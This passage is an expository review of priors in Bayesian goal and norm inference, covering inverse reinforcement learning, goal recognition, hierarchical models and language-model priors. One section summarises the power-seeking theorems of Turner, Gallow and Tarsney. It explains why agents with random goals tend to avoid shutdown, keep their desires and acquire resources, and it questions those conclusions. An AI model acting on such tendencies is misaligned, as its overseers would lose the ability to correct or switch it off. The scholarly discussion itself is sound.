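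Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proved in 2007 that an earlier method with no stated prior is equivalent to using one under certain conditions. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's algorithm from 2000 returns a single reward function. When the observed agent behaves perfectly and the observer knows its whole policy, this is the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior.

The centre of the prior matters most for states about which the behaviour gives no evidence, because the posterior for those states equals the prior. If the colleague has never had the key to a locked cupboard, a helper with a prior centred on zero will treat opening it as neither good nor bad. With a uniform prior from 0 to Rmax, the helper would expect to find half the maximum reward inside, perhaps more than in any cupboard the colleague does use. The zero-centred prior is more cautious, but a helper using it still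 assumes that unfamiliar things are harmless on average, which is a bad assumption if the cupboard holds someone's medicine.

Ramachandran and Amir first ran their method with a uniform prior on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. The true rewards came from a Gaussian distribution, so the prior was wrong, but the method still recovered the rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. In a second experiment, an agent searched for treasure in simulated dungeon adventure games. The states recorded facts such as whether the agent had a key and whether a door was locked. Most such facts make little difference to a state's value; for instance, a locked door is irrelevant to an agent that is already picking up the treasure. They therefore used an Ising prior, adapted from a physics model of magnets, which links the rewards of states that differ in a single fact. It did significantly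 better than either the uniform or the Gaussian prior, so knowing which states were similar helped more in this experiment than the exact shape of the distribution over each state's reward.

### Whether evidence outweighs the prior

In the kitchen, the evidence outweighs the prior fairly quickly. Each trip to the kettle multiplies the odds of tea against soup by 0.881/0.5 = 1.76. Splitting soup into three kinds divides the starting odds by 3, and two trips make up for this, since 1.76 × 1.76 ≈ 3.1. If the colleague keeps going to the kettle, a helper with the three-goal list gives tea a probability above 0.9 after four trips, while a helper with the five-goal list needs six.

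This only works if the evidence distinguishes between the hypotheses. Trips to the kettle never distinguish tomato soup from lentil, so the odds between them stay the same as in the prior. The helper must also be able to wait for more evidence. If it acts after the first trip, it acts on a posterior of 0.587 or 0.352, and its action may affect what it sees next. Suppose the helper with the longer list takes out yesterday's soup and starts to warm it. The colleague wanted tea but accepts a bowl to be polite, so the helper never sees the second trip to the kettle.

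Albrecht and colleagues measured this effect in 78 games. In each game, two players repeatedly choose between two actions, and each player ranks the four possible results from 1 to 4. The players agree on the best result in 21 of the games. One player was a program that held a probability distribution over ten possible types of opponent. After every round it updated the distribution by Bayes' rule, and it chose the action with the highest expected payoff over the next few moves. The ten types were always the opponent's true type and nine others generated at random. Games lasted 100 rounds when the opponent was a randomly chosen type, and 10,000 rounds when it was a simple learning program that adapted to the first player's actions.

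The researchers repeated these games with ten priors. One was uniform. Four favoured types against which the program's best play would produce a high score, measured by the program's own payoff, the opponent's payoff, their sum or their product. These priors raised the score to the tenth power, so a type that scored 50% higher than another got about 58 times the probability. Four more used the same measures, but chose the probabilities to limit the loss from planning against the wrong type. The last, a random prior, gave almost all the probability to a random half of the list.

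The program often identified the true type within three to five rounds, and in most cases within twenty. Yet the prior still affected its long-run payoffs, and many of the differences were statistically significant. Different priors led to different opening moves, the opponent responded to those moves, and the two players settled into different patterns. With some types in the study, an early mistake can have lasting effects. A "trigger" opponent, for example, cooperates in a particular sequence of moves but plays defensively for the rest of the game after a single deviation. The program may already have deviated before it has identified such an opponent.

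Planning further ahead could reduce or increase the effect of the prior. A program that looks far enough ahead can detect that its opening was poor and steer the game back towards better results. But a moderately longer view can also reveal differences between types that only appear several moves later. The program's opening then depends on which types the prior makes likely, whereas a short-sighted program would open the same way under any prior. Looking far enough ahead to recover from a poor opening is often impractical, because computation grows exponentially with the number of moves.

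The random prior was a control for the possibility that any prior concentrated on a few types might beat a uniform one simply by making the program more decisive. It gave no consistent advantage or disadvantage over the uniform prior. The priors based on payoffs had consistent effects. Favouring types that would be profitable for the program raised its own payoffs, while favouring types that would be profitable for the opponent raised the opponent's payoffs, the total payoff and the fairness of the result.

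Albrecht and colleagues conclude that programs could compute their priors automatically to serve a chosen aim. These priors are optimistic, since they favour profitable opponents when the researchers had no reason to think such opponents were more common. When the opponent was a random type from the list, the uniform prior was accurate, and a program that planned perfectly over the whole game could not have gained on average by replacing it. The benefit of optimism therefore probably comes from making up for limited planning. Optimism also did little harm in these experiments because the true type was always on the list, and the program could soon correct a mistaken prior.

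Each type in this study is a policy, which specifies how the opponent will act after any history of moves but not what the opponent wants. Policies are easier to distinguish than preferences, because any difference between two policies shows up in behaviour if play reaches the right situation, while two different preference functions may never lead to different behaviour. The effect of the prior could therefore last even longer when the hypotheses are preferences, although the study did not test this.

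### An agent nobody has observed

When an observer has no behaviour to learn from, predictions about an agent depend entirely on the prior. This case has attracted most attention in the debate over future AI systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that some means, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals, so intelligent agents are likely to pursue them whatever they ultimately want. Philosophers call this thesis instrumental convergence. If it is true, an observer can predict something about an agent without knowing anything about its goals.

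Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this into a mathematical question by asking what most reward functions favour. For example, a visitor chooses between two doors. The first leads to a machine that sells only crisps, and the second leads to a kitchen where the visitor can choose tea or salad. Under an exchangeable prior, which is unchanged when the outcomes are swapped, crisps, tea and salad are equally likely to be the visitor's favourite, so the second door is best with probability 2/3. With nine choices behind it instead of two, the probability would be 9/10.

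Turner and colleagues reach such results by counting rearrangements. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to crisps, tea and salad. Crisps get the highest reward in two of them, so the second door is best in the other four. The same count holds for any three different rewards, so the result does not depend on the shape of the prior. Nor does it depend on whether the designer measures preferences by w or by an exchange rate, because any rescaling that preserves the order of the outcomes preserves which one is best. But it does depend on how the designer divides up the outcomes. If the machine sells three flavours of crisps and the visitor may care about the flavour, there are five outcomes, and the second door is best with probability only 2/5.

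The theorems extend this reasoning to agents that move through a network of states. If the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, then under certain conditions the first action is optimal for at least half of the rearrangements of every reward function. Being switched off usually counts as one state that the agent can never leave, whereas staying on gives it access to many others. So for most reward functions, an agent maximises its long-run average reward by avoiding being switched off. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, replacing the usual score with a range of reward functions. Most of these favour keeping the player alive, because the player can reach thousands of other final situations by avoiding the nearest ghost.

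"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines a measure called POWER, which is roughly how well an agent can do from a given state, averaged over possible reward functions. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and only the long run matters, a dead end has a POWER of 1/2. A choice of two final states has a POWER of 2/3 and a choice of three has 3/4, because these are the average values of the best of two and three draws. The action that is best for most goals does not always lead to the most POWER. In the paper's counterexample, one road leads to a junction from which the agent can reach any of three final states, and another leads more directly to two of the same three. The junction has more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3, but the direct road is best for two thirds of goals, because for those goals the junction is a detour.

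The theorems count rearrangements, so they need no prior. Moving from "most reward functions favour this" to "this agent will probably do it" introduces one, because that step treats all rearrangements as equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this assumption. They say that an observer without prior information should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power under their conditions, but that people do have information, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also note that their theorems cover optimal behaviour, and that trained systems are rarely optimal.

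### Whether random goals tell us about real ones

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* tests Bostrom's thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, with randomly chosen desires. Gallow assumes that her expected desire is the same for every possible world, that her actual desire for each world is as likely to be above that average by any given amount as below it by the same amount, and that her desire for one world reveals nothing about her desire for another. He proves that for any two acts in a one-off decision, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if one of them gains resources or saves her life.

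The result is consistent with the example with the doors. The visitor has three complete plans: crisps, tea and salad. For any two plans, each is equally likely to be the better one, as Gallow's theorem requires. The second door is more likely to lead to the best plan because two of the three plans go through it.

Gallow finds three biases of this kind. The first favours acts that leave less to chance, and appears when Sia has three or more acts to choose from. The expected value of an act with a certain result is Sia's desire for that result, while the expected value of an act with many possible results is an average of her desires, which tends to be nearer the middle. The certain act is therefore more often the best, and more often the worst. In Gallow's example with three acts, the act that leaves least to chance has a 38 per cent probability of being the best, and the act that leaves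 most to chance has a 29 per cent probability.

The second bias favours acts that allow more choices later, as with the doors. The third favours keeping one's present desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose freely between a and b, or change them in a way that guarantees she will choose a. If she may also care about whether her desires change, there are three possible outcomes, and two of them require keeping her present desires. If the value she places on each outcome is drawn independently from the same distribution, she will keep her desires with probability 2/3.

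Gallow argues that these biases give little support to predictions of catastrophe. A bias towards later choices can favour risking death. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Far more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so with random desires she is much more likely to play. An act can also be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either.

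The weakest of Gallow's assumptions is independence. People who like tomato soup tend to like lentil soup, and Ramachandran and Amir's experiments with adventure games showed that an observer can gain a lot by expecting similar states to have similar rewards. Similarity also weakens the argument from the number of options. If the kitchen behind the second door offers two soups that the visitor values identically, they count as one option, and the second door is best with probability 1/2 instead of 2/3. In an online discussion of a draft of his paper, Gallow said that he had chosen the most natural distribution he could think of, and asked critics which one they would use instead. That is a fair question for anyone who claims that most goals favour power, but if nobody can justify a particular distribution, that claim is hard to defend.

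Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, requires only that the prior treats all outcomes alike, rules out no range of preferences, and gives probability zero to agents who value every outcome equally. Utilities need not be independent. An agent's power in a given position depends on which lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, it can bring about from there.

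Tarsney considers three ways in which one position can give an agent more power than another. In the simplest, the agent can bring about everything it could in the other position, and something more. He proves that an agent with random goals is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. For example, visitors might choose between a room with tea and a room with tea and salad. Half of them prefer salad and take the second room. The other half prefer tea, so they have no reason to favour either room. If they toss a coin, the second room gets 75 per cent of all visitors.

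A stricter condition requires the stronger position to increase the agent's ability to bring about any of the possible outcomes. Suppose one machine gives out crisps, tea or salad with a probability of 1/3 each, while another lets the visitor raise the chance of any one of them to 0.4, leaving the others at 0.3 each. Every visitor who isn't indifferent between all three will choose the second machine. Tarsney suggests that general-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power come close to meeting this condition, though he admits that the comparison involves a good deal of idealisation.

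A looser condition compares positions that offer different outcomes by first letting the outcomes swap labels. Under this condition, the advantage can vanish. In Tarsney's example, the first option is a single lottery that gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The second option is a choice between two lotteries, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 makes the first of these two lotteries match the first option, so the second option gives strictly more power in this sense. But an agent who prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 does best with the first option, and an agent with the opposite preference does best with the second. The two preferences are equally likely, so the extra lottery doesn't change the odds that the agent chooses either option.

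Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is partly true but may predict little. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and no measure of power that works for random goals can rank every pair of options. The prediction is stronger for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

Tarsney and Gallow differ on survival partly because they describe the outcomes differently. Tarsney supposes that an agent that survives and does nothing could bring about the same outcomes as one that is destroyed, so survival can only add options. Gallow allows Sia to care about how an outcome comes about, so "destroyed" and "alive but idle" are different worlds that she may value differently. The soup example ran into trouble over how to divide up the possibilities, and that question is still open here.

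An agent may not seek power even if power would help it. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad separates Bostrom's claim that some things would help most agents reach their goals from the claim that most agents will pursue those things. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the second claim is much harder to establish, because agents have several goals and will not always sacrifice the others for one. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he isn't trying to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money.

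An observer also usually knows something about where a real agent's goals came from. Suppose the designers of an artificial visitor meant it to want crisps, and the observer is 90 per cent sure that they succeeded. If they failed, the observer has no idea what the visitor wants and uses an exchangeable prior. The probability that the second door is best then falls from 0.667 to 0.1 × 2/3, or 0.067, because the random-goal argument applies only if the designers failed. Tarsney notes that the wider argument for catastrophic risk depends on how hard it is to be confident, before an agent is deployed, that training has removed an unwanted tendency. The figure of 90 per cent has to come from evidence about the designers and their methods, not from a default prior over goals.

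## Setting the prior from past behaviour and social norms

With a uniform prior, the helper treats a colleague it has known for years like a stranger. Suppose the helper remembers ten earlier visits, on which the colleague had tea six times, soup three times and salad once. It could use the shares 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 as its prior, but a goal that had never come up would have probability zero, and no later evidence could raise it. The usual remedy is to add a pseudo-count, an imaginary earlier visit, to each goal. With one pseudo-count each, the prior probabilities of tea, soup and salad are 7/13, 4/13 and 2/13.

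| Goal | Earlier visits | Prior | Likelihood of going to the kettle | Posterior | Posterior from a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 6 | 0.538 | 0.881 | 0.734 | 0.587 |
| Soup | 3 | 0.308 | 0.5 | 0.238 | 0.333 |
| Salad | 1 | 0.154 | 0.119 | 0.028 | 0.079 |

Pseudo-counts define a prior over the colleague's long-run habits, called a Dirichlet distribution. One pseudo-count per goal means that, before the first visit, the helper considers every mix of tea, soup and salad equally likely. This assumption is still uniform, but how the designer divides up the goals matters less as the record grows. Without a record, splitting soup into three kinds raises its total probability from 0.333 to 0.6. The same split raises it from 0.308 to 0.4 after ten visits, and from 0.301 to 0.314 after a hundred visits in the same proportions. Larger pseudo-counts make the helper learn more slowly.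 With ten per goal instead of one, the prior after the same ten visits stays closer to uniform, at 0.4 for tea, 0.325 for soup and 0.275 for salad.

Counting also assumes that every option was available each day. If the tea had run out on some of those days, choosing soup then is not evidence that the colleague prefers soup to tea. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) handles this by removing the goals an agent cannot reach and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. With no tea in the kitchen, the prior above becomes 0.667 for soup and 0.333 for salad.

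One model keeps a Dirichlet prior over each agent's goals and a separate prior over beta, and it updates both after each scene. The test used animations based on experiments with infants. In a typical episode, an agent chooses a blue object over a red one eight times. The model must then rate a ninth scene with the same choice as more plausible than one in which the agent switches. It succeeded on 99.7 per cent of pairs, while three neural networks scored between 26 and 48 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The model had the advantage of a hand-built description of how the animated world works.

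### When the observer has to infer the earlier goals

The helper knew what the colleague had wanted on each earlier visit, but an observer that sees only part of each visit has to infer the goals before it can count them. Researchers in AI planning call this task goal recognition. Gusmão, Pereira and Meneguzzi (2021), in *Inferring Agents Preferences as Priors for Probabilistic Goal Recognition*, found that most probabilistic methods in their field allow for a prior, but that almost all of them use a uniform one. A uniform prior is reasonable if the observer meets each agent once, but it wastes information in a system that helps the same elderly person at home every day.

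Their own method relies on landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every plan that reaches a goal. Boiling water is a landmark for tea. If tea has four landmarks and the observer has seen one of them, the likelihood of tea is 1/4. To estimate the prior, the program uses ten times as many earlier episodes as there are candidate goals. It guesses the goal of each episode with a uniform prior, so that the counts so far do not influence later guesses, and compares the guess with the true goal. If the true goal is among those tied for first place, the program adds one to the count of every goal in the tie. It also gives each goal one pseudo-count.

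Gusmão and colleagues tested this on four standard sets of planning problems, with two kinds of simulated agent. One always pursued the same goal, while the other pursued a favourite goal half the time and otherwise tended to choose goals similar to it. The table shows how often the true goal came first or tied for first.

| Problem set | Share of actions seen | Uniform prior | Learned prior, single goal | Learned prior, varied goals |
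|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 10% | 21.9% | 67.9% | 43.9% |
| Moving through a grid | 10% | 71.1% | 98.9% | 73.3% |
| Detecting intruders | 10% | 75.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Delivering goods | 10% | 62.2% | 100% | 79.6% |
| Stacking blocks | 100% | 100% | 100% | 65.6% |

The learned prior helps most when the observer has seen little of the current plan. When the observer has seen the whole plan, the uniform prior already gives the right answer every time, and in the block problems the learned prior makes the results worse. This is probably because of how ties were scored. With a uniform prior and a complete plan, an average of 1.5 goals tied for first place in these problems, and a tie that included the true goal counted as correct. The learned prior broke the ties, and must sometimes have favoured a goal that the agent often pursued but was not pursuing this time.

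The estimated priors were also inaccurate. In the block problems with 10 per cent of actions visible and a single-goal agent, the largest error in any goal's probability averaged 0.61. Gusmão and colleagues attribute such errors to the small number of episodes, but the counting rule also adds bias. It excludes episodes in which the program guesses wrong, so goals that are hard to recognise look rarer than they are. Gusmão and colleagues also point out that an adversary could exploit any method of this kind by pursuing goals it does not want in order to skew the prior.

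### Borrowing from other people's records

The helper has no record of a colleague who started this morning, but it has records of everyone else. A hierarchical model uses these records to learn about the population and its members together. It has a distribution over the office's average habits, a distribution over how much individuals differ from that average, and a distribution over each person's own habits. In a simple version, the average supplies a new person's pseudo-counts. If the office has tea on 80 per cent of visits and soup and salad on 10 per cent each, and the pseudo-counts add up to 20, a newcomer starts with 16 for tea, 2 for soup and 2 for salad.

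The total pseudo-count, 20, measures how alike people are, and the model learns it from the data. Suppose that in each of two offices, people have tea on 80 per cent of visits and salad on 10 per cent. In the first, each person has tea about four times in five. In the second, most people nearly always have tea, and a few nearly always have soup or salad. A model might learn a total of 100 pseudo-counts for the first office and 1 for the second. If a newcomer has salad on her first visit, the probability that she has it on the next is (10 + 1)/101 = 0.109 in the first office and (0.1 + 1)/2 = 0.55 in the second. Her first choice is weaker evidence of her preferences in the first office because everyone there has salad now and then.

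Borrowing from the rest of the office also misleads the helper about an unusual person. With prior pseudo-counts totalling 20, the helper still assigns a probability of 0.64 to tea and 0.28 to salad after a newcomer has had salad five times in a row. A helper that ignored the rest of the office and used one pseudo-count per goal would assign 0.75 to salad. The hierarchical helper needs to see fifteen salads in a row before it ranks salad above tea.

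Part of the problem is that the model assumes everyone's habits scatter around one average. Suppose it instead allows for two groups, with 90 per cent of people having salad on 5 per cent of their visits and 10 per cent having it on 80 per cent of theirs. After two salads, the probability that the newcomer belongs to the small group is 0.97, and the probability of a third salad is 0.77. This works only if the model allows for the second group, and it doesn't improve predictions for a person who resembles nobody in the records.

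Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, built a hierarchical model in which each demonstration has its own unknown reward function, drawn from a distribution that is also unknown. The program infers both the reward functions and the distribution. In simulated problems with twenty tasks and fifty-step demonstrations, the rewards it inferred led to better behaviour than those from a non-hierarchical method, and the gap widened as the number of demonstrations grew. The non-hierarchical method slowly got worse with more demonstrations because it treated them all as coming from a single reward function.

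Records of related tasks can improve the likelihood as well as the prior. In *KD-BIRL*, Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) consider an observer that has few demonstrations of a new task but many of older tasks whose reward functions it knows. In a hospital, for example, clinicians' notes may record what earlier treatments were meant to achieve. Mandyam and colleagues use the older tasks to estimate the likelihood, which describes how preferences lead to actions. They cite warnings that centring the prior for the new task on the average of the old rewards can bias the result or make it insensitive to new evidence.

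In the kitchen example, this means estimating the likelihood from records of past behaviour instead of the softmax rule. If colleagues known to want tea went to the kettle on 17 of 20 visits, the likelihood is 0.85 instead of 0.881. When there are many possible preference functions, few people in the records will match a given one exactly. Kernel density estimation therefore counts everybody, but gives more weight to people whose preferences were close to the hypothesis and to actions close to the one observed.

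In a simulation of treating sepsis, the program learned from four known reward functions and then inferred a fifth. With fewer than about 1,000 recorded steps of the new task, its estimates led to better treatment than those of a method that did not use the old tasks. They were also much less erratic than that method's estimates when it was given a prior fitted to the old tasks. The second comparison does not show whether old tasks belong in the prior or the likelihood, because the rival method also used a cruder approximation to the posterior. When the program used kernel estimates to learn a separate reward for each of the 25 squares in a grid, it found the best square but gave some others the wrong values.

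### Circumstances and traces

An observer can set a prior over a stranger's goals from the stranger's location. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023) make each goal's prior probability inversely proportional to the length of the shortest plan that reaches it. In one of their scenarios, a contestant, Alice, is 2 steps from a gold trophy, 3 from a silver one and 5 from a bronze one, which gives prior probabilities of 0.484 for gold, 0.323 for silver and 0.194 for bronze.

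Silver and bronze both lie to the south, and Alice walks four steps south. Her fourth step takes her past the silver trophy, so bronze becomes the most likely goal, although it was the least likely at the start. People who read the scenario agreed, while the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured silver. Over 18 such scenarios, the program's probabilities correlated at 0.927 with the average ratings of 46 people, compared with 0.658 for GPT-4. These results support the program as a whole but don't isolate the effect of the prior, because Ying and colleagues did not test a different one. The rule also needs care outside a game show. People often arrange to be near what they want, which supports the rule, but a colleague who sits next to the fridge by chance does not necessarily like salad.

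A room can hold evidence about people who have left it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, start from the observation that people have usually been acting in an environment before a robot arrives, so its present state already reflects what they want. An unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that somebody has been walking round it. To turn this into a likelihood, the robot adds up every past that could have led to the present state:

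P(state | preferences) = sum over all pasts that end in this state of P(past | preferences)

Suppose a teapot stands on the edge of the kitchen counter. Each day, the colleague has a 20 per cent chance of knocking it off if they do not care about it, and a 2 per cent chance if they do. The helper arrives after ten days and finds the teapot whole. The probability of this is 0.98¹⁰ = 0.817 if the colleague cares and 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107 if they do not, so a prior of 0.5 that the colleague cares rises to 0.88. The helper can use 0.88 as its prior when it first sees the colleague act.

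The probability that people care depends on how long the helper thinks they have been at work. If it assumes one day instead of ten, the probability rises only to 0.55. Shah and colleagues also found, in small simulated worlds, that their robot stayed unsure what people wanted when it assumed too short a past. Assuming too long a past did little harm to inferences about what to avoid, but spoiled inferences about what to pursue. For example, two apples in a basket suggest some interest in apples if someone has had a few minutes to pick them, but very little if they have had all day.

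The method can also be used to infer which changes people want. In one simulation, a battery was missing from the store and a toy train was running, and the robot inferred that it should keep the train supplied. Two rival methods that penalised any change to the room let the train stop unless the robot's instructions mentioned it. But when the vase stood far from any route the person would have taken, the fact that it was intact was no evidence that the person cared about it, and the robot broke it. The robot did better when it did not know where the person had started, because some of the possible starting points led past the vase. The program was given a model of how its world worked and a list of features that might matter. It estimated a single best reward function because sampling from the whole posterior was slow and noisy.

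*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) simplifies the idea by treating the present state as if people had chosen it from all possible states. A clean carpet beside a worn path then counts as a choice in favour of clean carpets. However, the method would not infer that people want something they did not bring about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people need but did not put there.

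### Where a norm enters the calculation

The office may also have customs, which complicate the use of past behaviour. Researchers distinguish descriptive norms, which concern what people do, from injunctive norms, which concern what people approve of. One can change without the other. *Regret, Uncertainty, and Bounded Rationality in Norm-Driven Decisions* (2025) cites evidence from the Swiss COVID-19 vaccination campaign that descriptive norms closely followed actual vaccination, while injunctive norms responded mainly to the tone of media coverage. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) makes approval part of its definition: a behaviour is normative if a general convention of reward or punishment encourages it or discourages the alternative.

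A custom can affect what the colleague wants, how they act regardless of their goals, or what they expect others to do. The helper has to represent these effects in different parts of the calculation. The results below are after one trip to the kettle, starting from a uniform prior unless the custom changes it.

| Custom | Where it enters | Tea | Soup | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.587 | 0.333 | 0.079 |
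| 90% of visitors want tea | Prior over goals | 0.962 | 0.030 | 0.007 |
| 90% of visitors go to the kettle first, whatever they want | Likelihood | 0.347 | 0.333 | 0.320 |
| The host makes tea for visitors, and the colleague expects this | Colleague's expectations | 0.161 | 0.677 | 0.161 |

If people customarily want tea, the helper gives tea a prior probability of 0.9 and soup and salad 0.05 each. Seeing the person walk to the kettle then confirms what the helper already believed.

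An office might have a custom of going to the kettle first, perhaps to switch it on for the next person. If 90 per cent of visitors follow the custom and the other 10 per cent choose by preference, the likelihood of a trip to the kettle is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.881 = 0.988 for tea, 0.95 for soup and 0.912 for salad. These values are so close that the trip is almost no evidence of what the visitor wants. A trip to the fridge would still be as informative as in an office without the custom, because only people following their preferences make it. It would raise the probability of salad to 0.587.

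In the last row, a colleague who wants tea leaves the kettle to the host and fetches the milk from the fridge. For that colleague, going to the kettle is now worth 0 and going to the fridge is worth 2, while the values for soup and salad stay the same. A trip to the kettle therefore becomes evidence that a colleague doesn't want tea. The colleague's behaviour depends on what they believe the custom is, so a newcomer who wrongly expects the host to make tea will behave the same way. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) likewise allows its model of human behaviour to include what people expect of others because of social norms.

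The helper cannot tell from a tally of first trips which of these rows applies. If 95 per cent of visitors go to the kettle first, most of them may want tea, or most may be following a rule. If they are following a rule and the helper infers a preference, it will often make tea for visitors who don't want it.

### Inferring the norms themselves

The helper can treat the custom as one more unknown. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.05 to a custom under which 90 per cent of visitors go to the kettle first whatever their tastes, and knows that tastes are evenly split between the kettle and the fridge. Without the custom, half of all first trips would be to the kettle, and with it, 95 per cent would. Each trip to the kettle multiplies the odds of the custom by 1.9, and each trip to the fridge divides them by 10. After ten trips to the kettle, the probability of the custom is 0.97. A single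 trip to the fridge then lowers it to 0.76.

If the helper is also unsure about tastes, those ten trips are much weaker evidence for the rule. If everyone in the office wanted tea, 88 per cent of visitors would go to the kettle, so the ten trips favour the rule over this explanation by a factor of only 2.1. Visitors who go to the kettle and then make a salad are far better evidence, because going to the kettle did not help them make the salad.

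Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built simulated agents that learn norms from apparent sacrifices of this kind. The agents live by an orchard and a river, and earn rewards by eating apples. A norm is either a prohibition, such as not taking apples from another agent's territory, or an obligation, such as cleaning the river within 20 steps when it is more than 30 per cent polluted. A learner assumes that the others all share the same norms, know them for certain and otherwise pursue their own interests. For each candidate norm, it calculates the value of each action to an agent bound by that norm, then applies the softmax rule and Bayes' rule as in the kitchen example.

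In the main test, a learner watched three experienced agents follow five norms drawn from 68 candidates. The learner accepted a norm when it gave that norm a probability of at least 0.95. After 300 steps, it had accepted an average of 83 per cent of the real norms. Earlier methods, which learned from reward and punishment alone, had needed millions of steps. But only 32 per cent of the norms the learner accepted were real, and this fell to 6 per cent when the experienced agents followed a single norm.

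The learner inferred some false norms because certain situations never arose. Other agents kept the river clean, so nobody ever moved about while it was more than 55 per cent polluted, and the learner inferred that doing so was forbidden. Other false norms arose because the learner updated each norm separately. If a rule applies when pollution is above 30 per cent, a similar rule with a threshold of 40 per cent explains much of the same behaviour, so the learner accepted both. The learner also failed to recognise a real duty to pay the agent who cleaned the river. Its average confidence in that duty reached only 0.4, because the payer had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed.

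Assuming that norms exist can also create them. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three learners together with no experienced agents, the learners tried out possible norms, took one another's attempts as evidence, and converged on a shared set. Many of these norms served no purpose, but an outside observer would still be right to infer them because the agents followed them. In another experiment with successive generations, prohibitions survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Obligations tended to die out even with lifespans of 600 steps, partly because each one applied to few agents, so newcomers rarely saw anyone follow it.

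Norms can also change by announcement. A helper that has watched a hundred visitors obey a custom will be slow to notice from behaviour alone that the office has dropped it, although one sentence could tell it so. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews methods that adjust confidence in a norm gradually as observations come in, without starting again. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) instead uses what people say. If a user tells her program to share her health conditions with her children and later tells it not to share her medical records, the later and broader ban cancels the earlier permission. If she allows the program to share her records but forbids it to tell her husband about her prescriptions, the narrower ban stands as an exception, whichever she said first.

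Olson and colleagues' program uses logical rules without probabilities, but it needs something like a prior for acts that nobody has mentioned. It can treat these acts as either forbidden or allowed by default. The researchers recommend forbidding them for sensitive matters such as private information and allowing them for ordinary acts such as sitting down. The program answered correctly in all 1,536 test dialogues. The researchers wrote these artificial dialogues to cover every combination of conflicting rules about a single kind of act, sharing a person's likes and dislikes.

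### Language models as a source of priors

A language model is trained on a large amount of writing about what people want, so it could supply a prior where the helper has no records. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest using one as a prior over norms. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses one to propose preferences that might explain an agent's choice of restaurant, and to estimate how likely each action would be under each proposal. Its method then applies inverse planning. In a second study, the researchers gave every method the same list of preferences so that they could compare the language model's inferences with exact Bayesian ones.

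*Reading the Room* (2026) argues that norms differ too much between communities, and change too quickly, for a model's training to keep up. A model therefore has to learn them on the spot, from sanctions that often do not reveal which rule somebody broke. *NormGym* (2026) tested how well language-model agents learn norms through interaction. The agents' beliefs improved most after they broke a norm themselves, less after they saw others break one, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. One model kept a false belief even after 173 moves by other agents had contradicted it, and gave it up only after its own violation. People who did the task said they relied mainly on watching others, or on a mixture of watching and their own experience. In the kitchen calculation, ten compliant visitors are enough to make a custom probable, so an agent that ignores compliance discards most of its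 evidence.

Good recommendations do not prove that a model has a good prior. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) notes that language models often fail to infer a user's hidden preferences without special training, and that training on Bayesian examples can make their choices match those of a Bayesian decision maker. But many different beliefs lead to the same choice. A helper that boils water may assign a probability of 0.5 or 0.9 to the user wanting tea, and the difference will affect what it does only when the stakes or the evidence change.

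Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) estimate a model's prior more directly in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*. They record the probabilities that a model gives to a fixed set of answers over many prompts, subtract the evidence that each prompt contains, and in effect average what remains. They first tried this on a cipher that shifts every letter of a message by the same number of places, from 0 to 25. The messages were random letters, so no shift was more plausible than any other, but all three small models that they tested favoured some shifts, each in its own pattern. A designer could use the same method to find out whether a model favours tea before anyone has moved. The estimate only summarises the model's answers, and Cheng and colleagues do not claim that the model stores such a distribution or reasons with it. Their main interest is in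 social stereotypes, such as which gender a model assumes when the text leaves it open.

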